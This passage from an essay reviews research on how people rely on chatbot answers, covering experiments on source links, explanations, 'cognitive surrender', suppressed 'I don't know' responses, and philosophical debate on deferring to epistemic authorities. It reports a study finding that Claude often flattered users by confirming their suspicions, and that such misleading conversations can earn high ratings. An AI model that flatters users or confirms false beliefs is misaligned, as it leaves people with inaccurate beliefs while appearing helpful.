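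In the main experiment, some people could have found the error without a source. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil came with population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way, and people still agreed with the answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The experiment can't show whether people missed the contradictions or noticed them and agreed anyway.

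Designers may also have to choose between raising overall accuracy and helping users reject wrong answers. Theta was right only half the time, far less often than current chatbots. With Theta, links alone produced the most correct final answers, 52.6 per cent against 51.5 per cent for links with an explanation. If a chatbot were right 90 per cent of the time and people followed it at the same rates as they followed Theta, links alone would give about 69 per cent correct final answers and links with an explanation about 74 per cent. A company that wanted the highest overall accuracy would then add the explanation, even though it makes users more likely to accept the chatbot's remaining errors.

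Experts who do look at the sources can still abandon a right answer. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 doctors, nearly all of them qualified specialists, to answer 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors answered alone, saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

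When doctors had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, those who found no source supporting CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and doctors already inclined to agree with CORA may have rated its sources generously. But the doctors were doing what supporters of source transparency recommend, and they were less likely to resist a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it.

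### Passages, explanations and claim-by-claim evidence

If the difficulty is the work of checking, designers can try to make checking easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a second AI. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had barely opened this material, so the results show how well people check when they do look at it, but not how often they would.

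People took an average of 46 seconds to reach a correct judgement with the article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the AI explanation. Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, between 81 and 86 per cent, but the groups made different mistakes. Judging by the average scores, people accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong answers when they had the AI explanation, 26 per cent with the article and 19 per cent with the paragraphs. The group with the paragraphs rejected about 16 per cent of the right answers, compared with 2 per cent in the group with the AI explanation.

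Short extracts from the source therefore saved time without making people too trusting, while a second AI's opinion saved more time but led people to miss most of the errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI explanations, since the researchers had told the second AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. An AI that argued both sides might do less harm.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tried a more detailed display for researchers who question a chatbot about scientific papers. Before a user asks anything, a language model breaks each paper into claims and the software finds the sentences that support them. After the chatbot answers, another model breaks the answer into claims, and the system matches these with claims in the papers. Users can click on a claim in the answer to see its match. The display also shows in red any relevant claims the answer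 left out, which an ordinary list of links would not reveal, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

PaperTrail itself uses AI to produce its display and can miss claims. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested its claim-extraction method on two existing datasets, it recovered 62 per cent of the listed claims in one and 88 per cent in the other.

They then asked 26 scientists and engineers at NASA to improve two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other, which linked sentences in the chatbot's answers to passages in the papers. Average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people left unchanged, on a scale where 1 means no edits. There was no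 measurable difference between reliance with PaperTrail (0.75) and with the simpler interface (0.73). Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more tended to edit less (r = 0.57). With PaperTrail, trust no longer predicted how much people edited (r = 0.06). One participant said they had not believed everything the AI said but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand".

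This measure of reliance is crude. A participant who checked every sentence and judged the draft sound would score as completely reliant, and nobody graded whether the final texts were correct. The conditions also discouraged thorough work. The researchers advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and the system took around 90 seconds to respond to a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote that it had made them depend on the AI more.

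The theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues plausibly explains the gap between trust and behaviour. PaperTrail made it easier to see when a claim lacked support or the answer had left something out. But to correct the draft, participants still had to read part of an unfamiliar paper, decide what it established and rewrite the text, and the display did little to reduce that work.

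## The view that confident answers replace the user's judgement

A person who wonders whether two medicines are safe together usually notices first that they don't know, and that discomfort leads them to check the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. Some psychologists argue that a chatbot ends the discomfort too early, because it answers within seconds, in complete and assured sentences, and the question stops feeling open. The patient still has the right to reject the answer but never thinks to do so. If this is right, users don't exercise their final say, and links to sources would do little good, because people mostly open a link when they already have a doubt.

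Shaw and Nave (2026) build a theory on this idea in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They start with two systems made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: System 1, fast intuition, and System 2, slow deliberation. They add System 3, "artificial cognition", which is reasoning done by a machine outside the person's head. In what they call cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator for the sums in a tax return. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as human, describes cognitive surrender as the case where the machine's answer replaces the person's judgement instead of supporting it.

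Shaw and Nave think surrender goes further than automation bias, because people may stop deliberating altogether and not know afterwards when or why they deferred. Whether software counts as a third system of thought is debatable, but the results of their experiments would have been the same if they had called the chatbot an adviser.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In Shaw and Nave's first study, 359 people came to a university laboratory and answered seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. The best-known puzzle of this type asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but simple arithmetic gives five.

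One group of 121 participants worked alone. The other 238 participants had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, and briefly justify each one.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. These rates cover only the puzzles where participants chose to ask, which may have been the ones they felt unsure about.

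Accuracy over all the puzzles, whether or not people opened the chat, is better evidence of the chatbot's effect because access to it was random. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer incorrectly.

The 79.8 per cent overstates how often the chatbot changed anyone's mind. Its wrong answer was the one the puzzle already tempts people to give, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many who "followed" the wrong advice would therefore have made the same mistake without it. A rough estimate of the damage divides the fall in accuracy by the share of wrong-advice puzzles on which people opened the chat, 52.8 per cent:

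$$\frac{45.8 - 31.5}{0.528} \approx 27$$

When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed it in about 80 of every 100 cases. In about 27 of those 80, they would have answered correctly without it, and in the other 53 they would probably have been wrong either way. This estimate assumes that having a chat window but not opening it didn't affect people's answers. That is plausible, since people in the second study who hardly used the chat did about as well as people without it.

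The chatbot can fairly be said to have replaced the user's judgement in those 27 cases. In the other 53, it can at most have removed the chance of a second thought. It may also have made people surer of a mistake, because average confidence was 77.0 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it. Confidence did not fall measurably among people who happened to receive more of the wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. They count every case of following wrong advice as surrender, and every case of rejecting it and getting the puzzle right as offloading. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, reached the wrong answer of ten cents and then found that ChatGPT agreed would count as having surrendered, despite having thought about it. The results show that people's accuracy depended heavily on the chatbot's, but they are weaker evidence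 that people had stopped thinking.

### What a deadline, money and feedback changed

The second study gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds for each puzzle. Participants who had no time limit and opened the chat followed right advice 80.3 per cent of the time and wrong advice 74.6 per cent of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. The deadline did not make participants measurably worse at telling right advice from wrong, but it lowered accuracy generally. Right advice made up for much of that loss. People who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent right under the deadline when its advice was right, compared with 32.6 per cent for people facing a single puzzle without the chatbot.

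In the third study, 450 people took part online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle, immediately, whether they had got it right. In this group, those who opened the chat rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without money or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2 per cent of the time compared with 87.6 per cent. Both changes made their reliance more appropriate, so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot.

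They still followed most of the wrong advice. Money and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles on their own, which complicates the picture:

| Share of puzzles right | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available, advice wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice lowered performance by about 12 percentage points in the ordinary group and 19 in the group with money and feedback. By this measure, the incentives raised everyone's performance without reducing the harm from wrong advice. The comparison is rough, because the figures without the chatbot come from only one puzzle per person.

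The study also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. People seldom get feedback so quickly outside a laboratory. Someone who accepts a wrong reading of a tenancy agreement may not discover the mistake until the landlord keeps the deposit.

Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies with an online group that had repeated the first, giving 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. When people opened the chat and its advice was wrong, they followed it in 73.2 per cent of cases, rejected it and got the puzzle right in 19.7 per cent, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1 per cent. In *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with both researchers, Shaw said that people adopted wrong answers over 80 per cent of the time, which is slightly more than the Study 1 figure and well above the pooled one.

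### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would rather have given no answer, which is more central to the claim that people no longer notice their own ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would tend to invent an answer. In the first experiment (1a), the model answered live. In the others, participants saw answers it had given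 earlier, which were nearly all wrong. At least one, that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, was right according to the researchers' own answer key.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
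| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The first two columns include blank answers and random typing as well as "I don't know". Without AI, the share of these responses varied a good deal between experiments. It was lowest in Experiment 2, perhaps because asking people to rate their confidence after each question encouraged them to guess. With AI, the share never exceeded 8 per cent.

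It is worrying that people with the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones. Saying "I don't know" less often is not bad in itself, since somebody who looks up a fact should stop saying it. Access to the AI was random, so the drop in correct answers means that the AI led some people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. In Experiment 2, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people on their own and 75.9 for people with the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the risk is greater than with a search engine, where conflicting results might make people pause.

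Paid participants won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". Payment made people ask the AI somewhat less often, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in Experiment 2 and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Experiment 3. In all three experiments that used payment, it also raised the share of right answers among people with the AI, but they remained less accurate than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people more willing to say "I don't know" and that the AI would weaken this effect. Payment clearly increased this willingness only in Experiment 3, by about the same amount with and without the AI.

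In Experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. The results changed little, which is not very surprising, since people who had the choice had requested advice on most of the questions anyway. But the experiment does answer the possible objection that only people who seek advice defer to it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a ready answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their figures also fit a different explanation. Under the payment rule, a person whose chance of being right is *p* can expect to gain from answering, in cents, if

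$$10p - 10(1 - p) > 0$$

which holds whenever *p* is above one half. In the paid part of Experiment 2, people with the AI put their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. If they believed that figure, answering was the sensible choice, and their threshold need not have moved at all. Their mistake was in the confidence itself, since they got only 17 per cent of the questions right. The difference matters for remedies. Reminding people that they may say "I don't know" could help if their threshold has dropped, but probably does little for someone who feels three-quarters sure.

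### Conversations outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments answered questions that a researcher had picked, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people ask of their own accord. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard with only four levels.

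The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users "disempowered", in the sense of having less accurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. The rates for severe cases are from a summary by Anthropic:

| Category | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
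| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions to it, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between one in 70 and one in 50 conversations for each category. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

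These are all rates of potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said it "wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a minimum, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't necessarily return to say so.

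In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but it stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise these ratings could make the problem worse. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether behaviour had changed or only the kind of user who leaves ratings.

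This evidence supports the view only in part. In the reality category, the most common problem was flattery, where Claude confirmed what users already suspected about a colleague or an ex-partner. Outright invention was rare. Confident flattery is harmful, but it strengthens a judgement the user has already made rather than replacing it. The value and action categories fit the view better, because users asked what to do and seldom pushed back.

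Even there, many users had plainly noticed that they were handing over a decision. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. Someone who types "tell me what to do" knows there is a choice to make, contrary to the psychologists' account, in which users miss that moment. Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only if the person ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values.

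These rates also don't measure how often users follow a chatbot's answers. A patient who asks one question about verapamil, reads a plausible wrong answer and closes the window may leave no sign in the conversation that they believed it. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own models as raters, and about 60 per cent of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it has since replaced.

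### If the chatbot were usually right

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time, and the one Marcoccia and colleagues used was wrong nearly always. Current models do far better on ordinary questions. Shaw and Nave had to instruct theirs to make mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the models often answered correctly, though all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle.

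Shaw and Nave's own figures show how much this matters. If a chatbot is right on a share *r* of the puzzles, and people treat its advice as they did in Study 1, their accuracy in per cent will be

$$71.0\,r + 31.5\,(1 - r)$$

This exceeds the 45.8 per cent that people managed alone once *r* passes about 0.36. A chatbot right four times in ten would have raised these people's accuracy slightly, and one right 95 per cent of the time would have raised it to about 69 per cent. On these puzzles, the behaviour that Shaw and Nave call surrender would improve accuracy with almost any chatbot worth using.

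They largely accept this. They write in their paper that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) Nave says that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". He is troubled that wrong advice leaves people less accurate than they would have been alone, and that people with the chatbot also feel more confident.

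Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they used an unreliable AI so that nobody could explain the deference as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The AI was unreliable, but nobody told participants that the questions were chosen to make language models fail, and no feedback revealed it. If participants expected the AI to know about films because such systems usually do, they were following a reasonable policy in a situation designed to make it fail. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

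The high error rate is less of a problem for the follow rates. Participants mostly had no way of knowing how often the chatbot was wrong, so they presumably treated each answer much as they would at home. The experiments greatly exaggerate how often people end up with a wrong answer, but they may not exaggerate how often people follow a wrong answer when they get one. Skitka's simulator experiment gives some support for this, since students followed most of the wrong instructions even though the aid rarely gave one.

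The puzzles were also very easy to check. Anyone told that the ball costs ten cents can add $1.10 for the bat and see that the total is too high. If people check when checking takes little effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues propose, few should have made mistakes here, yet most people who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong answers. The blue line in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes pointed to the error, but nothing in Shaw and Nave's chat window did, so people first had to suspect that there was one. Of the evidence in these experiments, this result best fits the claim that a fluent answer stops people from wondering whether it is right.

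Shaw also responds to the point about reliability by saying that a chatbot can be good at one subject and poor at another. In the call with The Capitol Forum, he describes people who find it dependable for writing code, begin to trust it more widely and eventually rely on it for mental health or original ideas, where it may be much weaker. This is plausible, but his experiments do not test it, because each participant did only one session with one kind of puzzle.

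Longer use does not always lead to more deference. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance accepted less of an AI's advice as the experiment went on, although all of it was sound.

The stakes in these experiments were low, at 10 or 20 cents a question. People may well do a sum before taking a tablet even if they wouldn't do one for 20 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that they don't know whether larger sums of money, or a threat to someone's reputation, would have had more effect. The lawyer Steven Schwartz filed invented cases even though his professional reputation was at stake, but one person's behaviour is weak evidence of how most people respond to risk.

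Small payments changed behaviour, which counts against the strongest form of the view. If a confident answer had replaced people's judgement, a ten-cent payment should not have restored any of it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". Yet even with money and immediate feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed 57.9 per cent of the wrong advice they asked for, on puzzles that most people in that group could solve alone.

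## The view that deferring to a more accurate adviser is reasonable

A patient who knows little about drug interactions will make fewer mistakes by taking a pharmacist's word than by working it out alone. Some philosophers argue that people should stop weighing their own opinion against an adviser's once they know the adviser is clearly more accurate. If they are right and chatbots are accurate enough, much of what Shaw and Nave call surrender is reasonable.

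The argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wanted to explain how anyone could have authority over a free adult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his "normal justification thesis", which holds that an authority earns its position by serving the people who follow it. Its directives bind them if, by following those directives, they would act better on the reasons they already have than by relying on their own judgement.

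Raz was writing mainly about governments, but part of his case is about error rates and applies to any adviser. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls it the track record argument, though she rejects its conclusion. Suppose a patient would get 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines right, a pharmacist would get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 42 questions, with the pharmacist right on 36 of them. The patient would get 90 right by always following the pharmacist, but only 75 by compromising and keeping their own answer in a random half of the disagreements. Raz assumes that the patient has no other relevant information, and much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

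Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working it out myself, then the authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" and is not simply added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows they are in a hurry, but doesn't weigh the hurry against the light. In a review of the book, Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

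### Reasons the adviser may not have

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against bad authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings are the best route to the truth, because the group shaped the beliefs they use to judge it. Preemption would also oblige a churchgoer who regards a pastor as a moral authority to believe his claim that women are morally inferior to men, whatever evidence the churchgoer has against it. Lackey would treat experts as advisers whose word is evidence to weigh with all the other evidence.

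Jäger (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *Epistemic Authority*, answers the first objection by arguing that a real authority must actually know more, so racists don't qualify. He admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong authority. Users could make the same mistake with a flattering chatbot of the kind Sharma and colleagues described, because a user who judges its reliability by how often it agrees with them will rate it highly.

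Jäger reports a reply by the philosopher Thomas Grundmann to the problem of outrageous advice. Grundmann argues that a layperson can reject an expert's claim without any expertise if other experts disagree, the claim contradicts itself or it implies something false in another field. For example, a doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day loses their authority. But a chatbot's mistakes are seldom so obvious, and participants in Kim and colleagues' study mostly agreed with wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves.

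A more everyday difficulty is that a layperson may know something the expert doesn't. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route and took off without explaining, and Bocheński obeyed. The instructor knew the route by heart but may never have considered the trainee's reasons. The track record argument supports Bocheński's decision to obey only if he couldn't use his calculations to judge when his instructor was likely to be wrong.

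### AI as an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, follows the philosopher Rico Hauswald in arguing that some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning systems in a good enough position to know about a subject that people have reason to defer to them. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert. Which label is right matters little for the patient with two medicines, because the track record argument depends only on how often the adviser is right.

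Lange thinks full preemption is too risky with AI and proposes that users treat its output as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default, but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

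This is closer to preemption than it sounds, since a user who finds none of the four situations defers. Its advantage is that a user can sometimes recognise these situations without being able to answer the question. The patient may not know how verapamil interacts with Paxlovid, but can see that the leaflet contradicts the chatbot, or remember that they didn't mention their kidney disease. Lange argues that this makes accuracy a reason for human oversight, separate from the usual reasons about accountability.

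Lange also thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to notice when deference is unsafe. Systems have become much more accurate since that paper appeared, but whether they meet the other two requirements depends on how companies test and present their products.

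### How accurate the best systems have become

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run programs, got 49 right for an average of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and GLM 5.3, the weakest of the five systems, got 21.

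The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then checked with the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra had been right in every one of these cases. An expert who had used those solutions to overrule Astra would have replaced correct answers with incorrect ones. Chandra and colleagues still think physicists need to choose the problems, because agents tend to propose ones that people find uninteresting.

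High accuracy on hard problems doesn't guarantee high accuracy on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, those five would get all four variants in a group right, four times each, 86 per cent of the time.

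The lower figure, 86 per cent, is the share of groups in which all 16 answers were right. One wrong answer excludes a group, so the figure doesn't mean that 14 per cent of the answers were wrong. If each answer independently had a 97 per cent chance of being right, only about 61 per cent of the groups would be free of mistakes. The actual share is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. A user who asks one question has roughly a 97 per cent chance of getting a right answer, but a company that uses the model for the same task all day should care more about the 86 per cent figure.

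For comparison, individual people without tools got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, not counting the variants. The comparison is rough because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved and at least one earlier model had got wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did worse at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Someone who asks a chatbot to count the tablets in a photograph therefore has good reason to count them too.

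Neither test covers ordinary advice about medicines or leases, but the results make it hard to argue that people are generally more accurate and should keep the final say for that reason.

### When review beats plain acceptance

Anna, in the example at the start, ended up with 70 right answers after reviewing a chatbot that was right on 80, so she would have done better to accept everything. Ben's review raised the total to 90. Whether review helps depends on four quantities:

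- *p*, how often the AI is right;
- *a*, the share of right answers that the user follows;
- *r*, the share of wrong answers that the user rejects;
- *c*, the chance that a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

The user finishes with a right answer either by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice and then finding the correct answer:

$$\text{accuracy with review} = pa + (1-p)rc$$

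Accepting everything gives an accuracy of *p*, so review is better only if

$$(1-p)rc > p(1-a)$$

The left side is the share of questions on which the user corrects a mistake, and the right side is the share on which the user throws away a right answer. Rearranged, the condition becomes

$$p < \frac{rc}{rc + 1 - a}$$

The follow rates from two experiments described earlier suggest roughly where this threshold lies. Shaw and Nave's figures are for participants in their first study who chose to consult the chatbot, and Kim and colleagues' are for answers without an explanation. The table sets *c* at 1, as if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one.

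| Experiment | Followed right advice (*a*) | Rejected wrong advice (*r*) | Review helps if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 0.927 | 0.202 | 0.73 |
| Kim and colleagues, no links | 0.672 | 0.218 | 0.40 |
| Kim and colleagues, with links | 0.734 | 0.318 | 0.54 |

Setting *c* at 1 is correct for Kim and colleagues' yes-or-no questions but too high for Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Across all of Shaw and Nave's studies, people who rejected wrong advice found the right answer about 73 per cent of the time. Using that rate for *c* would lower the threshold from 0.73 to about 0.67.

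Kim and colleagues' fictional AI was right half the time. That accuracy lies between their study's two thresholds, so reviewing the answers did slightly better than accepting them all when people had links and worse when they didn't. But all three thresholds are far below the accuracy of the best current models. If people reviewed answers as Shaw and Nave's participants did, but the chatbot was right 95 per cent of the time, then out of 100 answers they would reject about seven right ones and correct one wrong one. That would leave them with 89 right answers, compared with 95 if they accepted everything.

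These rates would not stay fixed as *p* changed. Participants didn't know how accurate the AI was, and people who learned that it was nearly always right would probably reject less of both its correct and its incorrect advice. Kim and colleagues also chose hard questions, so participants reviewed the advice less well than they would have on familiar topics. The thresholds therefore can't show that people should stop reviewing any chatbot that is right more than 73 per cent of the time.

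The formula is more useful for showing how good a reviewer has to be. With *c* at 1, reviewing an AI that is right 97 per cent of the time helps only if the user is more than 32 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. For someone who catches half of the errors, review helps only if they reject no more than about 1.5 per cent of the right answers. Shaw and Nave's participants were less than three times as likely to reject wrong answers as right ones. Experiments discussed later test this more directly by comparing people working with AI against the AI alone.

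Counting right answers also treats every mistake as equally bad. A patient who wrongly rejects an assurance that two drugs are safe together may make an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, while one who wrongly accepts it could end up in hospital. Even if the chatbot were right 99 per cent of the time and the patient reviewed its answers no better than Shaw and Nave's participants did, review would be worthwhile if a missed error were more than about 36 times as bad as an unnecessary call, as a dangerous drop in blood pressure plausibly is. When little is at stake, as with a question about film trivia, the patient may as well accept the answer.

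### Opacity, interests and shared errors

All of this assumes that the user knows roughly how accurate the adviser is. According to Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz's theory similarly holds that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Placani criticises the theory on that basis.

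Few people know how a thermometer works, but they reasonably trust it because it has a record of being right. A chatbot's accuracy varies from subject to subject, and users can't see its record on their kind of question. This is a more serious problem than the one critics often raise, that nobody can follow a language model's reasoning. Lange adds that AI systems don't show the hesitation that might warn a listener that a human expert is unsure. Published tests by subject would help more than an account of the model's inner workings, and a patient could use them without technical knowledge.

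Lange also suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they operate without social or economic pressures, but this is hard to accept for a commercial chatbot. The software earns no commission, but the company that trains it needs customers, and the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that customers can like a conversation that misleads them. High accuracy on physics problems doesn't show how a chatbot answers when its maker has a stake in the answer, such as when a user asks whether to pay for a better version. Lackey has since raised a related difficulty for preemption in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). An adviser who means to exploit people benefits if they have already put aside their own reasons for suspicion.

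The track record argument also covers only one person's decision at a time. Suppose a million people each ask whether the same two medicines are safe together. If they ask separate pharmacists who are each right 95 per cent of the time and err independently, about 50,000 people will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one chatbot that is equally accurate and always gives the same reply, there is a 95 per cent chance that everyone gets the right answer and a 5 per cent chance that everyone gets a wrong one. The expected number of wrong answers is the same, so each person has just as much reason to defer. But a chatbot error would affect all million people at once, and someone who asks a neighbour for a second opinion may get the same answer from the same chatbot.

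Real chatbots vary more than this. Kelly and colleagues found that roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Asking again may therefore expose only some errors. Asking a different model is less of a safeguard than it appears, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble. This weakens Lange's advice to hold back when another authority disagrees, since a second chatbot may share the first one's mistake. However, a company that discovers such an error can correct it for everybody at once, which no one can do with a mistaken belief held by thousands of pharmacists.

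### What accuracy leaves out

Raz allowed an exception for decisions where choosing for oneself matters more than choosing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who should choose his own friends even if government psychologists could choose better ones for him. Another example is a present for a parent. A friend might choose a better one, but choosing it oneself may matter more. Baril makes a similar point about moral and religious questions, where working out one's own reasons may be part of living well.

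The philosopher Stephen Darwall used the example of a financial adviser to challenge Raz. The client would make more money by following the adviser's instructions, yet has no duty to follow them. One possible reply is that such advice is conditional, because it applies only if clients want more money, and they may want something else. Much of the advice people ask chatbots for is conditional in the same way. A chatbot may accurately predict how a divorce would affect a couple's finances and children, but that prediction settles whether to divorce only once somebody has decided how much each of those things matters.

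Only the user knows some of the relevant facts, too. The patient with the undisclosed kidney disease might get a better answer by mentioning it, but will do so only if they realise it matters or the chatbot asks. People who know such facts can be much better reviewers than the experiments suggest, because they have a reason to reject particular answers that are likely to be wrong for them. Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzles had no such private information.

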